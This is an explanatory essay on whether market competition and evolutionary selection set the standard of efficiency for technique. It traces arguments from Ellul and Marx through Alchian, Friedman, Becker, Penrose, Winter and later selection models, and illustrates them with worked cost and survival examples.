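# Does Competition Decide What Counts as Efficient? Market and Evolutionary Selection as a Source of Ends for Technique

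## Why might competition, and not people, decide what counts as efficient?

Efficiency compares what a method yields with what it uses up. One furnace is more efficient than another if it gives more heat from the same coal, and one insurance office is more efficient than another if it settles more claims with the same staff. Before anyone can measure efficiency, someone has to decide which results count as output, which sacrifices count as input, and how to weigh one input against another. So efficiency always seems to serve an end that people have already chosen.

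An old argument in economics holds that survival in the market sets the standard of efficiency, and nobody has to choose it. Firms use different methods, those whose methods cost more than they earn go under, and other firms copy the survivors. The American economist Armen Alchian gave the argument its best-known form in 1950, though most of its parts are older.

### Ellul and the "one best means"

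The French thinker Jacques Ellul argued that people had already stopped choosing. He wrote about technique, which in its broad sense covers any organised method for getting a result, such as a loom, a filing system or a chain of command. His examples in *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1954) range from shaving to planning the Normandy landings. His formal definition is narrower and covers only methods that people reach by reasoning and that have "absolute efficiency" for their stage of development. Every technique is efficient under that definition, so the broad sense is better for asking whether a given technique is efficient.

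A swordsmith who shapes a blade by habit is already using a technique in the broad sense. Ellul argues that something new begins when people deliberately compare methods, calculate the results and keep only the most efficient, looking for the "one best means" in every field. In his view, nobody chooses once the calculation is done, because the result determines which method is used, just as four is greater than three whoever does the counting. He describes the person who seems to decide as only "a device for recording effects and results". Ellul calls this the automatism of technical choice.

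He also gives a reason that does not depend on arithmetic. People who keep to traditional or moral means compete with people who use technique, and they lose. He writes that having technique is "a matter of life or death" for individuals and groups alike.

Ellul's own examples weaken the arithmetical reason. Industrialists concentrated their plants as far as they could, then began to disperse them again. Some managers gave up high-production systems for steadier ones, even where output per head might fall. Ellul counts both changes as further improvements, made because the old method turned out to be less efficient "from another point of view". But comparing three with four was supposed to make a point of view unnecessary. The systems rank differently on output per head than on steadiness, and counting cannot settle which of the two matters more.

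### Why the ratio needs a valuation

In an entry on efficiency for Econlib, an online economics library, Paul Heyne argues that the term "technical efficiency" is meaningless. Energy is conserved, so in purely physical terms every engine puts out as much energy as it takes in and is perfectly efficient. An engineer who prefers one engine to another is counting only the useful work, and calling work "useful" is a value judgment.

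That seems too strong, because once people have agreed on the output and the input, they can measure technical efficiency, the physical output per unit of physical input, such as tonnes of steel per tonne of coal. But a method usually has several such ratios, and they can rank methods differently. Goodwin, in *Is efficiency always the goal?*, concludes more carefully that people must adopt a standard of value before they can apply the idea of efficiency, and that economists have traditionally adopted money.

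Suppose two methods make the same batch of goods. Method A takes 10 hours of labour and 2 units of fuel, while Method B takes 6 hours and 5 units. An hour of labour costs 20 throughout.

| Method | Labour | Fuel | Cost with fuel at 20 | Cost with fuel at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hours | 2 units | 240 | 260 |
| B | 6 hours | 5 units | 220 | 270 |

B saves four hours of labour but burns three extra units of fuel, so it is cheaper than A only while four hours of labour cost more than three units of fuel. At a wage of 20 an hour, the two methods cost the same when fuel is about 26.67 a unit. B wins if fuel is cheaper than that, and A wins if it is more expensive. A change in the fuel price can therefore change the winner even though A still gets more output from each unit of fuel and B still gets more from each hour of labour.

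Ellul's comparison of three with four fits cases where one method is at least as good as another on every count and better on some. A method that took 10 hours and 3 units of fuel would lose to A at any positive price of fuel, because it uses more fuel and saves nothing. No one needs prices to choose between such methods. But most practical choices involve giving up some of one thing to save another.

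Karl Marx gives real cases of the same reversal in *Capital Volume One*. He argues that a society concerned only with saving labour would compare the labour needed to build a machine with the labour it replaces, but a factory owner compares the machine's price with the wages it replaces. Wages differ between countries and periods, so the owner's comparison can come out differently even when the quantities of labour are the same. Marx argues that this is why inventors in England were producing machines that only North Americans used. Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine, but the English did not use it because they paid stone-breakers so little that the machine would have raised costs. On some English canals, women still hauled boats in place of horses.

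Laws, as well as wages, could affect whether owners bought machines. Mine owners turned to machinery only after Parliament had barred women and young children from the mines. These cases do not depend on Marx's theory that labour is the source of value, since they rest on comparing a wage bill with the price of a machine.

### How prices and bankruptcy might do the choosing

If efficiency needs weights, and prices are weights, then perhaps no one has to choose an end. Heyne gives the example of a corner lot that could hold a petrol station, a block of flats, a florist or a restaurant. Everyone in town may have a slightly different preference, but the owner can take the highest bid without judging between them. In 1934 a group of people who cared about hawks bought a mountain in Pennsylvania where hunters had been shooting them, and made it a sanctuary. Their purchase made a sanctuary the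 most efficient use of the mountain by the money standard, and they did not have to persuade the public or the legislature first.

Heyne acknowledges that this arrangement has a drawback, since it counts only the valuations of people who are willing and able to pay. Prices therefore reflect some people's ends and not others'. Who sets the prices and the rules behind them is a large, separate question. The reply depends only on no single person choosing the end for everyone.

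Competition then selects between A and B through bankruptcy. Suppose fuel costs 20 and the batch sells for 230. A firm using B makes 10 on each batch, and a firm using A loses 10. The owner of the second firm may like A because it employs more people or makes less smoke, but she can keep using it only as long as somebody covers the loss. In economics, a firm's realized profit is the profit it actually makes, whatever its owner was aiming for. If firms can last only by making a realized profit of at least zero, that requirement is the selection criterion, or the condition for survival. The selection environment is the prices, laws, buyers, lenders and rivals that together set this condition.

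The economist Frank Knight stated the conclusion in *The Economic Organization*, a primer first printed privately in 1933. He writes that competition tends "to force the employment of the most efficient available productive technique" and to push labour and other inputs into their "most important use" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2014). The word "important" raises the same difficulty as Heyne's "useful", unless buyers' bids settle what it means.

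Marx had described the forcing decades earlier with a worked example. A workshop makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Materials and wear cost 6 shillings and wages 5, and the articles sell for a shilling each, which leaves the owner 1 shilling. One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Materials and wear now cost him 12 shillings, and wages still cost 5. To sell twice as many articles he drops the price to tenpence, takes 20 shillings and keeps 3. A rival who matches that price while working in the old way takes 10 shillings a day and spends 11. He must adopt the new method or close, forced by what Marx calls a "coercive law of competition". When every workshop has adopted the method, the innovator's extra gain disappears.

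Marx thought the same pressure reached well beyond machinery. He writes that free competition has power over every individual capitalist, whatever that person's good or ill will. His best evidence is an 1863 petition in which 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to limit working hours for children and others. The firms deplored the evils of the existing system but wrote that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent those evils. Employers have an obvious motive for blaming their rivals, but this account is easier to believe because the firms were asking for a law that would bind them too.

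In Blackburn, for example, mill owners voluntarily agreed to shorten working time for a fixed period that ended in late 1871. The richer owners, who both spun and wove, used the general drop in production to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for it.

### What selection requires

The owners Marx describes mostly change their methods under threat. Other firms never change, and they disappear. Both processes shift the mix of methods in the trade, and biologists have a general account of how such shifts happen.

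Selection is a process in which things that vary and can be copied survive or spread at different rates because of their differences. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) gives three conditions for it: variation (individuals differ), differential fitness (different types survive and reproduce at different rates), and heredity (offspring resemble their parents in how well they do). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes this as perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin leaves the mechanism of inheritance open and says that cultural inheritance would serve, so anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits may evolve.

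Bakeries could meet the conditions for selection. They differ in their ovens and shifts, some of those differences affect whether a bakery stays open or adds a branch, and a new branch takes over the recipes and routines of the old one. Heredity is the condition they are most likely to fail. If managers change their methods every few months, or copy only what is easy to see from outside, success this year does little to predict which bakeries will succeed next year, and selection can do little to spread successful methods.

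Selection does not require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria live in more broth than they can eat. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises even though both have enough food. Similarly, in a growing market, one method can crowd out another without any firm going bankrupt, because the firms that use it open branches faster.

Fitness is the expected rate at which a type survives and is copied in a given environment. The rate is "expected" because luck also affects survival, as when a well-run bakery burns down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* counts differences in reproduction as natural selection only when they are due to differences in fitness between types in a common environment. If one bakery outlasts another because its town has lower rents, the difference is due to the towns and doesn't count as selection.

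Which type is fitter depends on the environment, just as which of methods A and B is cheaper depends on the price of fuel. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA, a molecule that an enzyme can copy. When a chemical that hinders the copying was present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. If the two started in equal numbers and grew without limit, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary RNA by more than 1,400 to 1 after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage.

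### Three claims that people run together

The reply to Ellul's problem is really several claims, and the evidence for one of them can look like evidence for the rest.

The most modest claim is that competition removes some methods. Marx's figures show how, and the Staffordshire petition suggests that experienced owners felt the pressure. This claim does not depend on firms being clever or markets being fair. It also leaves much undecided, because many different methods may survive.

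The claim that competition keeps the best methods is a much bigger one. It requires that somebody has tried the best method, that firms fail because of their methods and not their luck, and that conditions stay stable long enough for better methods to affect which firms survive. It also depends on what "best" means. If it means the least labour, the stone-breaking machine is a counterexample, and Marx, who firmly believed that competition coerces firms, called England a scene of "shameful squandering of human labour-power". Ellul, following the economist Thorstein Veblen, similarly argues that capitalism holds technique back, because firms buy up patents to keep new machines out of use and cannot afford to replace old ones as fast as inventors improve them. If "best" means most profitable at current prices, the claim is far easier to defend, but it implies little about efficiency in any other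 sense. If "best" just means "able to survive", the claim is true by definition.

The boldest claim is that the methods that survive competition show what technique is for. On this view, whatever competition selects for becomes a de facto end, which people treat as the goal of the surviving methods although nobody chose it. This has some plausibility, because if every firm that acts against profit disappears, profit shapes the remaining methods about as thoroughly as a deliberate choice would have. But one could accept that and still say that bread is for eating, and that profit is the condition on which bakers can keep baking. The Staffordshire potters seem to have seen their position in the second way. They knew what the market required of them and what they would have preferred, and they asked Parliament to change the requirement.

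## What did Alchian claim, and how did Friedman change the claim?

By the late 1930s, economists had noticed that business people did not behave like the firms in their textbooks. A textbook firm maximises profit by comparing its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, with the extra revenue the unit brings in. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that owners instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. Others, notably Fritz Machlup, defended the textbook theory. According to *The Maximization Debates*, an overview on the HET Website, Machlup compared an owner with a driver overtaking a car, who judges the situation without solving any equations.

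Alchian thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. If the market removes unprofitable firms, economists can predict a lot about the firms that remain without knowing how their owners think.

He came to this view partly through military planning. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces the paper to Alchian's work at RAND, a research organisation that the US Air Force set up in 1946. Alchian studied the labour that went into 22 types of wartime aircraft. Engineers predicted this labour with a learning curve, log m = a + b log N, where m is the labour per pound of aircraft for the Nth plane built. In a common version, labour fell by 20 percent each time the number of planes doubled, which makes b about −0.32. Alchian found that for a run of 1,000 planes such predictions were wrong by 25 percent on average, so a planner had no sound basis for choosing the cheaper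 of two bombers if their predicted costs differed by 10 percent.

RAND's economists also had what they called the "criteria problem". A large RAND study of bombing systems, which the Air Force received in January 1950, measured money spent, weight of aircraft lost and number of crews lost, each per unit of damage. The analysts relied mainly on money, largely because it was the easiest to calculate. Their Air Force critics, nearly all former aircrew, were furious. Alchian joined the search for a single yardstick to settle such comparisons, which RAND never found.

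### Why "maximise profit" is not an instruction

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, begins with an objection he credits to the economist Gerhard Tintner. Any action an owner might take has many possible results, and the results of different actions overlap. Suppose a baker can keep her single shop, which will earn between 8 and 12 next year, or open a branch, which will leave her with anything from a loss of 20 to a profit of 50, all equally likely. The branch has the higher average, 15 against 10, but it could easily earn less. Alchian calls it "nonsensical" to ask which of two such choices is the maximum. One will turn out to have been more profitable, but when the baker decides, she has only two ranges of possible outcomes and needs some way of preferring one to the other.

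The baker could follow a clear rule and maximise her average profit, so Alchian goes too far if he means that no such rule exists. His better point is that the average leaves out the spread of possible profits, so adopting the rule already settles how much risk she should bear. The branch has a two in seven chance of making a loss, which matters a great deal to a baker with no savings. Even an owner who cares only about money also has to decide how much risk to accept.

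Alchian's second source of uncertainty is that some problems have a best answer but involve too many variables for anyone to find it.

### Adoption by the environment

Alchian therefore focuses on which firms survive rather than how their owners make decisions. He writes, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A firm that makes a profit of 5 when it could have made 50 stays open, whether the 5 came from skill, habit or a lucky guess.

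He adds that success is relative. The fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs, and "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." A firm's profit depends on its rivals because their prices affect what it can charge. In Marx's workshop example, the old method failed the profit test only because a rival had found a faster one and cut his price.

Alchian distinguishes two ways firms can come to suit their circumstances. In adaptation, an individual changes to fit the environment. In what he calls adoption, individuals stay as they are and the environment determines which of them last. For example, plants can grow towards the sunny side of a building without wanting anything, because leaves that happen to get more light grow faster.

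In Alchian's main illustration, which is deliberately unrealistic, thousands of travellers leave Chicago, each picking a road at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might well admire their drivers' foresight. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed route. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing what the drivers think.

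This gives Alchian an answer to the surveys of business people. In the earlier example, at the higher fuel price, method A costs 260 a batch and needs 10 hours of labour, while method B costs 270 and needs 6 hours. If a batch sells for 275, firms using either method can survive. If the wage then rises from 20 an hour to 25 and the price of a batch settles at 305, A costs 310 and B costs 300, so the firms using A begin to close. If half the firms used each method at first, average labour per batch falls from 8 hours to 6 once all the firms using A have closed, even though every owner could truthfully tell a researcher that she had not changed her methods when wages rose.

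Alchian predicts which direction the mix of firms will move. He says explicitly that he is not predicting that any particular firm will change.

### Luck, imitation and the low rock

If survival does not require foresight, it is poor evidence of foresight. Alchian illustrates this with a game from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians form pairs and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. Alchian reports that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and that if players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

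The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is roughly √(2/(πN)). For a million pairs playing every day of the year, that gives about 4,700 pairs at the end of the first day, 78 after ten years and 8 after a thousand. Alchian's figures are a little high, but he is right that almost all the pairs drop out very early and the few that remain look durable. A pair that has lasted ten years has about a one in ten chance of lasting a thousand by luck alone. So we can't infer anything about a firm's management from its having survived a hundred years until we know how many firms started out and what risks they ran. Alchian even suggests that there may be fewer old firms than chance would produce, whereas others had thought there were more.

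Random behaviour can also produce the best possible action, provided there is enough of it. Alchian notes that if enough people bet at random, somebody will pick the winner in all eight races of the day. But with ten horses in each race, it would take about 100 million bettors to expect one such winner. Most industries have far fewer firms than that, so the best method may not be among those that anyone has tried.

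Alchian then reintroduces purposeful behavior into the model. Owners who cannot calculate the best action copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional markup or a "proper" advertising policy. A practice that looks like blind custom may have been copied because it once worked. Some owners copy badly, and occasionally the mistake is an improvement that others then copy. Alchian calls imitation, innovation and positive profits the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

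But imitation is a weak form of heredity. Someone who copied the habits of Borel's last eight pairs would gain nothing, because those habits had nothing to do with the pairs' survival. Levallois notes that several later critics saw a serious gap here, since Alchian never explains what keeps a firm's behaviour steady over time. In his example of the travellers, he simply assumes that they stay on their roads.

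Owners can also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubts that this will take them to an optimum. He imagines a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can reach the top of its rock by always climbing, but it might have to go down first or jump to another rock to reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a bakery that would do best with a completely different kind of oven may face two years of losses while it changes over, and without reserves it will close before it benefits.

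Changing conditions make it even harder to learn from a trial. If flour prices move while the baker is trying out a new shift pattern, she cannot tell which of the two changed her profit. She learns only whether the result was tolerable. Alchian concludes that the economic system arrives at success through what he calls a "blanketing shotgun process", in which many firms try many things and some succeed.

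### From positive profit to maximum profit

Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to write the argument down, drew a stronger conclusion in 1951. He argued that where firms compete actively, only those that have come close to the best position open to them, through luck or skill, will survive in the long run. Economists can then make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximise its profit.

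Whether this follows depends on how far the price falls. With labour and fuel both at 20, method A costs 240 a batch and B costs 220. If a batch sells for 245, firms can survive with either method. If competition pushes the price down to 220, only firms using B survive. They earn zero profit, which is now both the least a firm needs to survive and the most it can earn.

Alchian had already considered this reply. He wrote that equating the two under perfect competition hides an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption". Moreover, even fierce competition can select only among methods that firms have tried. Suppose a third method would cost only 200, but nobody has tried it. It puts no pressure on the price, so the firms using B survive although they could do better.

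Milton Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's paper for the *Journal of Political Economy*, made the stronger version famous in a 1953 essay on method. He was defending economics against the complaint that its assumptions were unrealistic, and argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions. Friedman's examples included leaves, which spread around a tree as if each sought the most sunlight, and an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he could do the mathematics of colliding balls. He argued that firms similarly behave, over a wide range of circumstances, as if they were maximising their expected returns.

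To support this, Friedman appealed to natural selection. Owners might act from habit or at random, he argued, but a business prospers and can expand whenever their behaviour happens to be "consistent with rational and informed maximization of returns" (quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, 2017). Otherwise, it tends to lose resources and can last only if somebody adds more from outside.

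The problem is in the last step. A firm using method A in a market where batches sell for 245 is not maximising, but it makes 5 on every batch and needs no outside help. Friedman's claim leaves out firms that do less well than they could but still survive, and most of Alchian's paper is about these firms. Friedman also said that individual firms behave like maximisers, whereas Alchian predicted how the average firm would change when conditions changed.

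Friedman's billiard player does not show that successful competitors reach an optimum either. The example is a good illustration of Alchian's relative success, because experts are people who beat other players, and a club champion may still miss plenty of shots.

Friedman hedged his claim, writing only that natural selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis, and he put more weight on the hypothesis's long record of not being contradicted. He also referred to expected returns because he accepted Alchian's point that nobody can maximise profit in advance. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* nevertheless describes Friedman's argument as the extreme form of economic selection and Alchian's as much milder.

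Levallois thinks Alchian and Friedman were closer than this suggests. On this reading, Alchian also expected industries to fill up with maximising firms, and he borrowed as much from physics, where gas molecules moving at random together produce a predictable pressure, as from Darwin. Some of Alchian's sentences fit this reading, such as his statement that conditions may push the surviving firms towards an "unknowable optimum". But in his conclusion he warns that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting firms to converge on the action that perfect foresight would have chosen. The milder reading fits both that warning and the grasshopper.

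Garcia Gojon (2023), in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, shows how wide the gap can be with a small model of two firms that each choose at random among nine combinations of inputs and outputs. If a firm makes a loss, a new one that also chooses at random replaces it. A firm that at least breaks even repeats its choice for ever. In the long run, both firms earn the maximum profit in only 16 percent of cases. In 52 percent they are profitable but fall short of the maximum, and in 32 percent they only break even. The model leaves out two things that would strengthen selection, since firms don't imitate each other and no third firm can enter and undercut them. Still, it shows that removing loss-makers is not enough to make the surviving firms maximize profit. Something else has to put pressure on them, and in 1964 the economist Sidney Winter began to work out what that would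 have to be.

### Becker's random shoppers

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker returned to Alchian's starting point and asked how much of economics would still hold if people chose irrationally. In *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish translation of his paper, he names Alchian's article as his greatest debt. He focused mainly on the law of demand, according to which people buy less of a good when its relative price rises.

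Suppose a household has 60 to spend. Bread costs 2 a loaf and cheese costs 6 a piece, and the household picks at random among all the combinations that use up its money. A large number of such households will buy 15 loaves and 5 cheeses on average, which is the midpoint of what they can afford. Now the price of bread rises to 3. To separate the effect of the price change from the effect of being poorer, Becker raises each household's budget to 75, which is just enough to buy the old average at the new prices. The new midpoint is 12.5 loaves and 6.25 cheeses. On average, the households buy less bread and more cheese, even though each one still picks at random.

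Becker also considers households that buy what they bought last time if they can. One that bought 6 loaves and 8 cheeses now needs 66 to buy them again, which it can afford. One that bought 24 loaves and 2 cheeses would need 84, which it can't afford, so it has to change. The households that have to change are the heavy bread buyers, and they will probably buy less bread, though not all of them have to.

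Murray (2024), in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, quotes Becker's conclusion that households behave "not only 'as if' they were rational but also 'as if' they were irrational". This is awkward for Friedman's way of arguing. If random shoppers and careful ones both obey the law of demand, the law's success is no evidence that shoppers are maximising anything.

The argument for firms is slightly different, because Becker does not think a budget limits them as it limits a household. Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, explains that firms face a limit on losses. At a higher price, more methods and scales of production cover their costs, so more firms can stay in business and supply rises. At a lower price, some firms have to close. As before, neither effect depends on how the owners make decisions.

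Becker saw his paper as a defence of ordinary economics. Shalizi thinks it damages ordinary economics instead, and says that "This assumption is superfluous, therefore it should be retained" would be a strange rule of method. Economists usually infer people's wellbeing from what they buy, because they assume people buy what they value. But Becker's households would produce the same downward-sloping demand while buying things they did not especially want. Heyne's defence of money as a standard of efficiency assumed that bids express what people value, and that cannot be inferred from the law of demand.

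### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose raised a more basic difficulty in a 1952 article, ten years before Becker's paper. She criticised Alchian's argument along with two biological analogies by the economist Kenneth Boulding. Levallois explains her reasons in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*. Penrose argued that firms consist of people with intentions, and that comparing them with organisms leaves out the most important part of the explanation. She also thought that such comparisons gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and made it seem inevitable, which drew attention away from ethics and public policy. As a warning she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had likened big business to a fine rose that a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the buds around it.

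She also had a logical objection. If economists could tell which firms would survive, she argued, they would know how to make a profit, and then business people could know it too.

Alchian replied in 1953 that "the theory I presented stands independently of the biological analogy". He had added the analogy only because readers of a draft thought it would help. He also distinguished knowing the conditions of survival from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. He seems right on both points. His examples of the travellers and the coin-tossers involve no biology, and an economist may know that higher wages favour firms that use less labour without knowing how to run a bakery with fewer bakers.

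In her best objection, Penrose asked what would make firms compete, as Alchian's argument requires, if they were not seeking profit. Alchian answered that she had confused intended profit with realized profit, since the market selects firms only by the profit they earn, whatever they intended. According to Garcia Gojon, Penrose said in her rejoinder that intense competition had become a *deus ex machina*, something Alchian brings in from outside to make his argument work.

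Israel Kirzner later made a related complaint about Becker. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) explains that Becker's shoppers take prices as given. But prices come from what buyers and sellers do. If everyone acted at random, prices would be partly random too. The HET Website's overview adds that, in Kirzner's view, the wrong firms might then keep making profits. Liberty Matters (2017) develops Penrose's point similarly: somebody has to notice an opportunity that others have missed before the market can select a profitable method.

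Alchian is more convincing than Penrose about what the test is. A firm that loses money closes whatever its owner intended, and a firm that makes money by accident stays open. But Penrose better explains why the test is hard to pass, which is that rivals in a market help determine where profits can be made. Alchian's analogy of the road leaves this out, because the petrol is there before anyone sets out and one traveller's success takes nothing from another.

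Suppose a hundred firms all use method A, which costs 240 a batch, and sell each batch for 260. One of them happens to find method B and now makes a profit of 40 a batch, while the others still make 20. If its owner just pockets the extra profit, the other ninety-nine can carry on indefinitely. They are in danger only if she cuts her price or uses the profit to expand, as Marx's innovator did. Lewontin's bacteria automatically turn extra food into more bacteria, but a firm turns extra profit into growth only if someone decides to use it that way.

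A few owners who want to earn more may be enough to force a better method on everyone else, even if most of the trade are not maximisers. Alchian could accept this, because the second half of his paper is about owners who pursue profit by copying, experimenting and taking risks. But the point weakens the idea that competition produces an end nobody chose. If Penrose is right, the pressure the Staffordshire potters complained of had to begin with somebody who wanted the extra profit.

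## Does competition favour firms that maximise profit?

Friedman claimed that the firms that survive natural selection behave as if they were maximising expected returns. Economists now call this the market selection hypothesis and also apply it to financial markets, where it means that the traders who survive behave as if they were fully rational. If closing loss-making firms is not enough to make the hypothesis true, business must also move from moderately profitable firms to very profitable ones. Economists have mostly explained this shift by reinvestment, which lets firms that earn more grow faster.

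### How profit becomes market share

Suppose firms cannot borrow or sell shares, so each has only its own capital and the profit it keeps. If every firm keeps all its profit, its share of the industry's capital changes each year as follows:

next year's share = this year's share × (1 + the firm's return) / (1 + the average return)

The average return weights each firm by its capital. A firm that earns less than the average loses share, even if it makes a profit. Biologists use the same equation for types of organism that reproduce at different rates.

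If a firm starts with 1 percent of an industry's capital and earns 10 percent a year while all its rivals earn 5 percent, the average return in the first year is 5.05 percent, and the firm's share rises to 1.10/1.0505, or about 1.047 percent. The ratio of the firm's capital to its rivals' starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year. The firm has half the industry's capital once that ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes log 99 / log(1.10/1.05), or about 99 years. If the rivals earned 9 percent instead of 5, it would take about 500 years.

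Competition can be just as slow in more detailed models. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison, who simulated competition among organisations using estimates from earlier studies. Their simulated industries took a very long time to stabilise, and weaker strategies often survived if they had become well enough established early on.

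The calculation also assumes that nobody takes any money out. If the owner of the 10 percent firm spends half her profit, the firm grows at 5 percent a year, like its rivals, and its share stays at 1 percent although it is twice as profitable. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, prove more generally that if two owners are equally patient, the one whose firm earns a consistently lower return eventually loses her whole share. But a more patient owner can make up for a lower return by spending less. An owner who earns 10 percent and puts 94 percent of her money back each year grows by 3.4 percent, because 1.10 × 0.94 = 1.034. An owner who earns 5 percent and puts back 99 percent grows by almost 4 percent and will eventually overtake her.

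### Winter's conditions

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, set out to find the conditions under which Friedman's claim would hold. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, notes that economists often quote Friedman's essay but know Winter's critique much less well. Winter continued the work in a 1971 article and then in a book with Richard Nelson, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In the book, firms largely follow decision rules and sometimes search for better ones. The most profitable firms tend to drive the others out of business.

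For this to happen, firms have to keep their rules. If the 10 percent firm changed its methods after 20 years and lost its advantage, it would have reached only 2.5 percent of the industry. Profitable firms also have to expand and copy their rules into their new plants and branches. These requirements are close to Lewontin's conditions of heredity and differential fitness.

Nelson and Winter showed that under such conditions an industry can end up looking as if every firm maximised profit. But Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that Nelson and Winter's model keeps prices fixed and gives every firm access to the same technology. The same rule is therefore the most profitable throughout, and reinvestment only has to spread it.

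Nelson and Winter recognised this weakness and warned that the ranking of rules by profit may change with market conditions. The growth of the winning firms can itself change those conditions. In the earlier example, method B burns more fuel than method A but costs less while fuel is cheap. As the firms using B expand, they may raise the price of fuel until the two methods cost the same. B then stops spreading, so the industry may settle with both methods in use.

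The economist Tjalling Koopmans complained in 1957 that people who base their belief in profit maximisation on selection should build their theory on selection itself. Winter (2008) makes a similar criticism in *Competition and Selection*. He treats "a firm must maximise profit to survive" as an informal summary of a group of theorems, and says that stating the theorems exactly shows how strong their assumptions are.

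Some of those theorems are still impressive. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo 2009) models firms that don't think at all. One new firm enters the industry in each period, even if there is no profit to make. It draws its output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its accumulated losses exceed its accumulated profits. Even so, the only firms left in the long run are very likely to be those that happened to draw close to their most profitable output and also have the best technology and the most favourable demand. This happens because new firms keep entering until prices are so low that only the best-placed firms can cover their costs. In Winter's models, expansion has the same effect.

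Luo's result requires each firm to be tiny compared with the market, entry to cost very little, and a long time to pass. In the model, each firm sells a slightly different product, so it can sell more only by cutting its price, and its most profitable output is smaller than the output that would minimise its average cost. Firms that produce at the lowest average cost do not survive. So even where selection favours maximum profit, the surviving firms may use more resources per unit than they need to.

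### Why a profit-maximising firm eventually fails

The models so far have left out bad luck. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, study a firm whose earnings vary at random around an average. The firm adds its earnings to its capital, pays some money out to investors, and fails if its capital falls to zero. They measure profit by these payouts, because investors gain nothing from earnings that stay in the firm forever. A firm maximises profit if it maximises the expected total of its future payouts, discounted at the rate of interest.

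The best policy is to set a ceiling on capital, pay out nothing below it, and pay out any excess above it. When the firm has little capital, keeping another dollar is worth more than a dollar because it helps protect later payouts. That protection matters less as capital builds up, and at the ceiling a dollar kept is worth exactly as much as a dollar paid out. The result assumes extra capital brings diminishing returns.

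But a firm whose capital never exceeds a fixed ceiling can always suffer a run of losses long enough to ruin it. However unlikely such a run is on any one occasion, the firm keeps returning to the ceiling and facing the same risk, so it eventually fails with probability one. If the owner can choose among projects, she chooses safe ones when capital is low, but near the ceiling she takes the one with the highest average earnings, however risky it is.

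A more cautious firm can last for ever. Suppose it pays out a fixed amount w each year, less than its average earnings m. If y is its starting capital and s is the variance of its yearly earnings, its chance of never failing is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

Suppose a firm starts with 100 in cash and earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the interest rate is 5 percent. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, the most profitable ceiling is about 84.

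| Payout policy | Chance of lasting for ever | Value today of expected payouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a year | 92% | 96 |
| 8 a year | 63% | 142 |
| Everything above 84 | 0% | 216 |

The owner who pays out 5 a year gives up more than half the firm's value in return for a very good chance of permanent survival. Dutta and Radner argue that investors may still fund such a firm, because firms differ and the better ones can offer the going rate without maximising profit. Suppose a firm could pay out 2 in today's value for every 1 invested, while investors can get only 1.5 elsewhere. The owner can promise them 1.5 and keep a quarter of every payout. If she leaves her quarter in the firm, the investors still get their 1.5, and the firm builds up a reserve that a profit maximiser would have paid out.

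New firms do not change the outcome. If some of each year's new firms have a chance of lasting for ever, the ones that last accumulate, while profit maximisers fail about as fast as they enter. Eventually, almost none of the surviving firms maximise profit.

"Long enough" may be very long. A firm that follows the ceiling policy in the table lasts about 120 years on average, counting from a time when its capital is at the ceiling. Suppose one such firm and one that will never fail enter the market each year. After a thousand years there would be about a thousand permanent firms and 120 profit maximisers, but after a hundred years the two groups would still be fairly close in number. An economist explaining the firms of a single decade could reasonably ignore the theorem.

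The result also depends on investors letting a firm fail. If they can put in new money after every crisis, a profit maximiser can survive indefinitely, although Dutta and Radner argue that investors would eventually stop if each rescue cost more than the last. Takeovers could also threaten the cautious firm, because somebody might buy it to pay out its growing pile of cash. If anyone could copy the best firm instantly and without limit, no profit-seeking investor would finance anything else, and Friedman would be right. Dutta and Radner think some delay in copying is enough to restore their result.

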